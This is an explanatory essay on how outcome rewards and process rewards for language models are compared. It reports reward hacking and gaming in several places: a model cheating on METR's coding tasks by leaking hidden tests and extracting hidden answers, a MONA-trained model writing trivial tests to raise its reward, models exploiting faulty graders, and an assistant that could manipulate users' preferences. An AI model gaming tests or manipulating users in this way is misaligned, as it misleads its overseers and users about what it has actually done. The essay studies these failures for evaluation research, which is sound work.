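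The process version of GRPO also adds up step rewards, but first normalizes them across the group. In a group with only the sound and the padded solution, the average step score is 0.84 and the standard deviation is about 0.25. The sound solution's opening step then gets an advantage of +0.73 and the padded solution's gets −0.73, which correctly favors the sound one. But the padded solution's four closing remarks get +1.78, +1.33, +0.89 and +0.44. Training would therefore discourage cancelling the sixes but encourage the model to end with obvious remarks.

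Taking the minimum also has drawbacks. Repairing any step except the worst doesn't raise the score, and a model can raise it by leaving out a difficult step instead of getting it right. The minimum is also sensitive to false alarms. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps, a sound ten-step solution has a 40% chance of at least one low score, and a thirty-step solution has a 79% chance.

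The best way to combine a PRM's step scores also depends on what they estimate. Zhang and colleagues found that in best-of-N selection, the product or minimum of the scores worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, which estimate whether each step is correct. For PRMs trained on sampled continuations, the last step's score worked better, because each score predicts whether the final answer will be correct and the last prediction has the most information. A developer who uses that last score as a reward is more or less rewarding outcomes again.

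### Training against an imperfect grader

*VeriGate* reports the clearest measured case of exploitation in the studies discussed here. Its smaller model, when trained on PRM scores alone, ended with less than half the accuracy it reached when trained on outcomes. The larger model lost only about one point, so the damage varies greatly. DeepSeek gave exploitation as one of its reasons for abandoning PRMs.

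Training with a process reward gave Palandye and colleagues long, often invalid traces. This looks like another case of a model exploiting its reward, but the evidence is weaker because the share of steps that would earn the reward fell during training. If the model had learned to exploit the reward, that share should have risen.

Picking the solution that a process reward model (PRM) scores highest can exploit the PRM's errors even when no model is trained on its scores, because the highest of many scores is often high by mistake. In the Qwen team's tests, using EurusPRM-Stage1 to pick from eight solutions gave an average accuracy of 61.6%, 4.6 points below a majority vote.

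One safeguard is to require a right answer as well. Wang, Guo and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if GPT-OSS-120B approved both the answer and the reasoning, and compared this with rewarding the answer alone. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains of 7 to 9 points that the abstract reports for the larger model are from three mathematics contests. On SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, the larger model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. The paper calls the improvements consistent and doesn't explain this drop.

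They also report that, across five graders, a grader's score on *PRIME* predicts the accuracy of the model trained with it, with an R² above 0.92. Nobody graded the trained models' reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether they made fewer lucky guesses or only became better at getting past a grader that had accepted over half of the lucky guesses in the benchmark.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the reasoning of the judges they trained. They multiplied the usual reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons. Rationale consistency was 37% with the combined reward and 25% with the verdict reward alone. This comparison is partly circular because the combined reward included almost the same quantity. Better evidence is that judges trained with the combined reward also did 3 and 7 points better on two benchmarks that score only verdicts.

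### A measure the model hasn't trained on

The reward used to train a model is a poor test of the result. Suppose 20% of a model's correct answers come from faulty reasoning traces, and a process reward model (PRM) detects 60% of these. Ignoring false alarms, the PRM flags 12% of the correct answers' traces before training. If training replaces all the detectable faults with sound reasoning, the PRM flags none, while the true error rate is 8%. If training instead replaces them with faults the PRM can't detect, it still flags none, but the true error rate remains 20%. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a different measure.

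Training pressure on a reasoning trace can also make it less informative about how the model reached its answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides traces from its automated graders during training.

A process-trained model therefore needs grading by a measure that played no part in its training. A different PRM isn't enough if it learned from the same step labels, because the two are likely to make the same mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) already applies this rule to graders. When it reports results on PRMBench, it leaves out every model trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of 800,000 step labels, because PRMBench's problems come from that set. The same standard would rule out much of Kim and colleagues' evidence for their chess model, whose rewards overlapped with the measures used to test it. For a model trained against a PRM, better tests would be annotators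 who don't know which model they are grading and, where the subject allows, formal proofs.

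## When is accuracy enough, and what else should a comparison report?

Accuracy is enough when the user needs only the final answer and can check it with a reliable test that covers everything that matters and that the model can't influence. A comparison can then skip grading the reasoning traces, which takes a lot of expert time. Otherwise, it should also report how sound the traces are, how well the models detect their own errors, how they perform on unfamiliar tasks and how much they cost.

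### A reliable and complete measure

As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues favor outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for other tasks. A measure is reliable if it passes good results and fails bad ones, and complete if it covers everything the user wants.

Outcome feedback suits chip design because a program can compute the power consumption and area of a proposed layout, and a model can learn from those figures without anyone explaining how to lay out a chip. It suits factual questions less well because a correctness score doesn't take sources into account, and readers will find it hard to rely on even a correct answer if they can't see which sources it came from.

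The rule for training also applies to evaluation, but it matters whether the models have trained on the measure. A measure with a loophole may rank models fairly as long as none of them has trained on it, but a model that has may have learned to use the loophole. Accuracy therefore needs a stricter check when it is also the reward.

### A program and a tutor

If a developer has tests that cover everything a program must do, and the model can neither see nor change them, a program that passes will do its job even if the reasoning behind it was muddled. If a failed attempt also wastes only the time needed to try again, the share of programs that pass is all the developer needs to know about quality. Real tests rarely cover everything. They often leave out security, speed on large inputs and whether another programmer could maintain the code, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests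 that reject correct solutions.

A tutor's main job is to show pupils the working, so a comparison of models as tutors should report the trace error rate as well as accuracy. Uesato and colleagues print an example from their outcome-trained model, chosen for its bad reasoning. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly works out that he uses six a day, but then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12. The answer key is reliable here, but it covers only the last line of what the pupil reads.

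### An agent that can cheat

An agent may be able to reach its score by improper means. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests are over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

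Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how these attempts are counted.

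| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Sol's rank among models changes too. At 11.3 hours it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours it would appear far ahead of both.

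METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. An estimate of 270 hours is also far beyond the length of any task in the set. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

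An answer key isn't enough to decide how to count these attempts. Someone has to look at how the model got its result and judge whether the method was acceptable. The prompt and the exact wording of the task may also affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could get different rates from the same model.

### The incentive to tamper

In *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research organization Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that rewarding outcomes will eventually lead a sufficiently capable system to interfere with the measurement if that is easier than doing the work. Developers can't fully specify what they want in the long run, so they reward a proxy that doesn't completely separate good results from results that only seem good. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score.

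Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from its users' overall satisfaction. It could raise its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant may still influence users' preferences, but training no longer favors doing so. Developers could also penalize manipulation, but only where they can detect it.

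Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better on any single metric. If so, a comparison based on one score favors the method that trained on that score. Ought prefers process supervision for its safety and its ability to handle tasks whose results take years to appear, which such a comparison can't measure.

In 2022 Uesato and colleagues listed tampering among the motivations that nobody had yet tested. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *MONA* (2025). In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote roughly ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A language model scored the test cases for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. The program earned a reward for each test it passed.

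This leaves a loophole. A model asked for a program that recognizes prime numbers, for instance, could write correct tests that cover only primes, then write a program that passes them all by always answering "yes".

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model in two ways, using the same scores and ten runs for each. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also counted towards the earlier step of writing them, so the model could earn more by writing easy tests. In their own method, MONA, each step received only its own score. The model with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. It earned a higher reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back, so a comparison based on the measured reward would have picked the model that was worse at programming.

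Both versions received step-level scores, so step-level feedback alone didn't prevent the gaming. They differed in whether later results could reward earlier steps. In another experiment, the approval score for a step came from letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The gaming returned, even though each step still received only its own score. Process labels derived from sampled continuations, like those in *Math-Shepherd*, may have the same problem because they also depend on the final result.

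The coding experiment shows that such gaming can happen but doesn't show how common it is. Farquhar and colleagues built the loophole on purpose, and each task had only two steps. To leave room for improvement, they told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, and they believe this affected what it learned. MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

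### What step approval rules out

Feedback on steps has its own drawback, because evaluators can reward only what they recognize as good. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this drawback will be very serious for advanced systems. The post responds mainly to the writer Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea, in which a supervisor audits proposed actions before anyone carries them out.

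In one of its examples, an AI system designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. To teach the system to ask useful questions, the auditor has to pick this one out from thousands that sound just as reasonable, which could take nearly as much work as repeating the project.

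The post's other example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. A system trained on their approval would have learned not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues agree that their method would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. The post also acknowledges that training on approval may not reduce performance today and may even improve it.

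The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much step approval will end up reducing performance. On a benchmark with a reliable answer key, any reduction would appear as lower accuracy. The benefit of step approval would appear only in tasks where the measure has a loophole, and only if someone checked the results in another way.

### Declining to answer

When a benchmark measures accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Users often consider a wrong answer worse, since a tutor that declines a question does less damage than one that teaches a mistake.

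Uesato and colleagues let models decline a question when the reward model's score for the chosen solution fell below a threshold. For the model trained on worked solutions, with a PRM choosing among its samples, declining 30% of the questions cut the error rate on the questions it answered from 14.1% to 2.7%, and declining half cut it to 1.5%.

Out of 1,000 questions, this system would get 141 wrong if it answered them all. If it declined 300, it would get about 19 of the remaining 700 wrong. The 300 it declined would include about 122 questions it would have answered incorrectly and 178 it would have answered correctly.

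The same rule cut the error rate about fivefold for the model trained on worked solutions, but only about threefold for the model trained on final answers. The second model's error rate started at 16.6%, so it would still get roughly 39 of its 700 answers wrong, about twice as many as the first. When both models had to answer every question, their error rates differed by only 2.5 percentage points.

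These figures describe a model and a reward model together, because the reward model determines what is declined. Step labels probably did not cause the difference, since the reduction was also about fivefold with an ORM. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong step is a better sign of a wrong answer when a model writes fewer faulty traces, but they say this needs further investigation.

### Stated confidence

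A user can also decide which answers to trust if the model states its confidence honestly. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this goal to the usual outcome reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 100% confidence receives 1 if right and −1 if wrong, for an average of 0.40. A model that states 70% receives 0.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong, for an average of 0.49. With the ordinary outcome reward, both would average 0.70.

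An answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average if the stated confidence is also p, and less at any other confidence. Since p² grows with p, the model still scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right, and it gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with low stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both rewards on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems. They removed some of the HotpotQA documents. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The "other tasks" are five or six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

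| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, trained task | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math | Correct answers | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | With calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
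| Big-Math | With calibration, after fine-tuning | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On HotpotQA, the two rewards led to nearly the same accuracy, but the calibration error was 0.37 with one and 0.03 with the other. A model with 63% accuracy would get an error of 0.37 by claiming certainty every time. The confidence of the model with the higher error was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

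According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. The table supports this only for tasks not used in training, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and from 0.45 to 0.49. The error fell on the tasks used in training, probably because the model was overconfident from the start and its accuracy rose towards its confidence. Some of the remaining error arose because the model, rewarded only for correct answers, never had to state its confidence during training. Prompting it to analyze its uncertainty first reduced the error slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA.

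Papers from 2026 also report overconfidence after outcome training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME'24 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. It is one of several papers that call this a limit of correctness-only rewards. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that some systems use stated confidence to decide which answers need a further check, so confident mistakes go unchecked.

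It is less clear whether better calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on the training tasks, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods made its model less accurate. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes supervising confidence during the reasoning as well as at the end. These comparisons concern rewards for confidence, so they don't show whether rewarding correct steps leads to better calibration than rewarding correct answers.

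### New kinds of problem

Accuracy on problems like those in training doesn't show how a model will do on different ones. Uesato and colleagues tested their GSM8K models on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH. Error rates ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. The gap between the best and worst models is only about 1.7 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. They report only final-answer errors for this test, so it is unknown whether the model trained on worked solutions still produced sounder reasoning traces on these problems.

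Damani and colleagues' results show that accuracy on one benchmark can be a poor guide to accuracy on others. Training on HotpotQA for correct answers raised accuracy by 23.3 points on HotpotQA but by 0.6 points on the other tasks. The three models trained on Big-Math scored within a point of each other in mathematics, but their accuracy on the other tasks ranged from 43.8% to 52.5%. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model that scored 43.8% on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, and they suspect that this made it forget some of what it knew.

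Checking the reasoning as well as the answer doesn't guarantee better transfer. Wang, Guo and colleagues' larger model did worse on SuperGPQA when trained with a reward for both than when rewarded for answers alone. Lightman and colleagues found that their process reward model, trained on feedback for each step, did better on unfamiliar exams than their outcome reward model, trained only on final answers, but they tested both only on choosing among finished solutions.

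### What the accuracy costs

Worked solutions take far more writing than final answers, and labeling a model's own steps also requires skilled readers. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates and accepted 21 as annotators. They later discarded the labels from four annotators, about a fifth of the total, because those four disagreed too often with the others. This left 9,856 step labels for training the PRM.

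Labels that cost little to collect can still require much more training. The ORM in the same study needed roughly 20 times as many training steps as fine-tuning on worked solutions, partly because each label contains little information.

Developers pay for labels only once but for output every time someone uses the model. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model trained only for correct answers wrote an average of 92 tokens per question, and the one also trained for calibration wrote 249, a difference of 157 million tokens over a million questions. When the researchers told the second model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, it wrote 113 tokens, with an accuracy of 61.7% and a calibration error of 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore required only 21 more tokens per question than the first model used, which a comparison of the full-length versions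 alone would have missed.

### How to run a fair comparison

Researchers should give both methods the same inputs. If they can't equalize both labels and compute, they should report how much of each the methods used. Before training begins, they should also name the intended use and the measure that matters for it. Otherwise, they can choose from ten measures the one that happens to favor their method.

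The next step is to repeat the training with several random seeds. Sampling more answers from a finished model doesn't replace this, because a second training run might have produced a different model. If the accuracy of repeated runs has a standard deviation of s points and each method has m runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

SE = s × √(2 ÷ m)

If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, three runs of each give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference in their means, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance. Eight runs of each reduce the standard error to 1 point. These figures cover only variation between runs, and the limited number of test problems adds more uncertainty.

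Each trained model then needs testing under several decoding settings, because Uesato and colleagues found different winners for single answers and majority votes. Useful measures would be the average accuracy of single answers, the accuracy of a majority vote, and the accuracy of answers selected by the same reward model for both methods. If one method produces longer traces, an equal number of samples favors it, so voting should also be compared using equal numbers of tokens. For example, 40 solutions of 400 tokens each use about as many tokens as 23 solutions of 700.

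Reasoning is easier to compare between checkpoints with matched accuracy, which is how Kim and colleagues compared it in chess, because a more accurate model solves more of the hard problems, where faulty steps are more common. Suppose one model solves 800 easy problems with a trace error rate of 5%. Another solves the same 800 with the same error rate, plus 100 hard ones with a trace error rate of 40%. Its overall trace error rate is 80 out of 900, or 8.9%, which makes its reasoning look worse. But it produces 820 sound solutions, compared with 760 for the first model, and reasons equally well on the 800 problems both solve.

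Researchers should use a separate validation set to choose which checkpoints to match, so that luck on the test doesn't decide the pairing. Two models with equal accuracy may still solve different problems, so the trace error rate on problems both solved is worth reporting separately. Researchers should also report each method's most accurate checkpoint, because matching can hide a real advantage in accuracy, and anyone choosing a model to use will want its best version.

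The last step is to grade the traces with a measure that neither method trained on, such as grades from annotators who read them blind and in random order. The number of traces matters as much as it does for accuracy. Distinguishing trace error rates of 10% and 15% by two standard errors takes about 350 graded traces per method, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference takes about 680. The 200 traces per model in the 2022 study were enough to detect its largest gaps but not the small ones. If a language model does the grading, researchers should compare its grades with human labels separately for each method.

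### An invented comparison

The figures in this table are invented. Method A uses an outcome reward and method B a process reward, and both start from the same base model. To keep the arithmetic simple, each method's accuracy is the same across programs, mathematics problems and agent tasks. We also assume there are enough runs and test problems to ignore sampling error.

| Measure (invented figures) | Method A | Method B |
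|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| Tokens per attempt | 400 | 700 |
| Trace error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Wrong answers after declining 30% of questions | 6% | 3% |
| Share of agent successes that involved cheating | 10% | 1% |

A developer with complete, hidden tests should choose method A because its programs pass more often and it uses fewer tokens. If the developer discards each failed program and tries again, and attempts succeed independently, one working program takes an average of 400 ÷ 0.84, or about 476, tokens with method A and 700 ÷ 0.80, or 875, with method B.

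A school choosing a tutor should prefer method B, because its sound-solution rate is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, compared with 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% for method A. Method A would match that rate only if its trace error rate fell from 20% to about 9.5%. If the tutor may decline 30% of the questions, method B also gives fewer wrong answers (21 in 700, compared with 42), despite its lower accuracy on the full set.

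For the agent, the ranking depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. Out of 1,000 tasks, method A succeeds 840 times, 84 of them by cheating. Method B succeeds 800 times, with 8 cases of cheating.

| Treatment of cheating (invented figures) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Discard | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| Count as failures | 75.6% | 79.2% |

Someone who wants the work done properly should count cheating as failure and choose method B. Discarding the cheating cases favors method A because it removes 84 tasks that the model didn't complete honestly, some of which it might not have been able to complete without cheating. If a cheating agent does more harm than one that fails, for example by damaging a system that other people use, method B's advantage is even larger.
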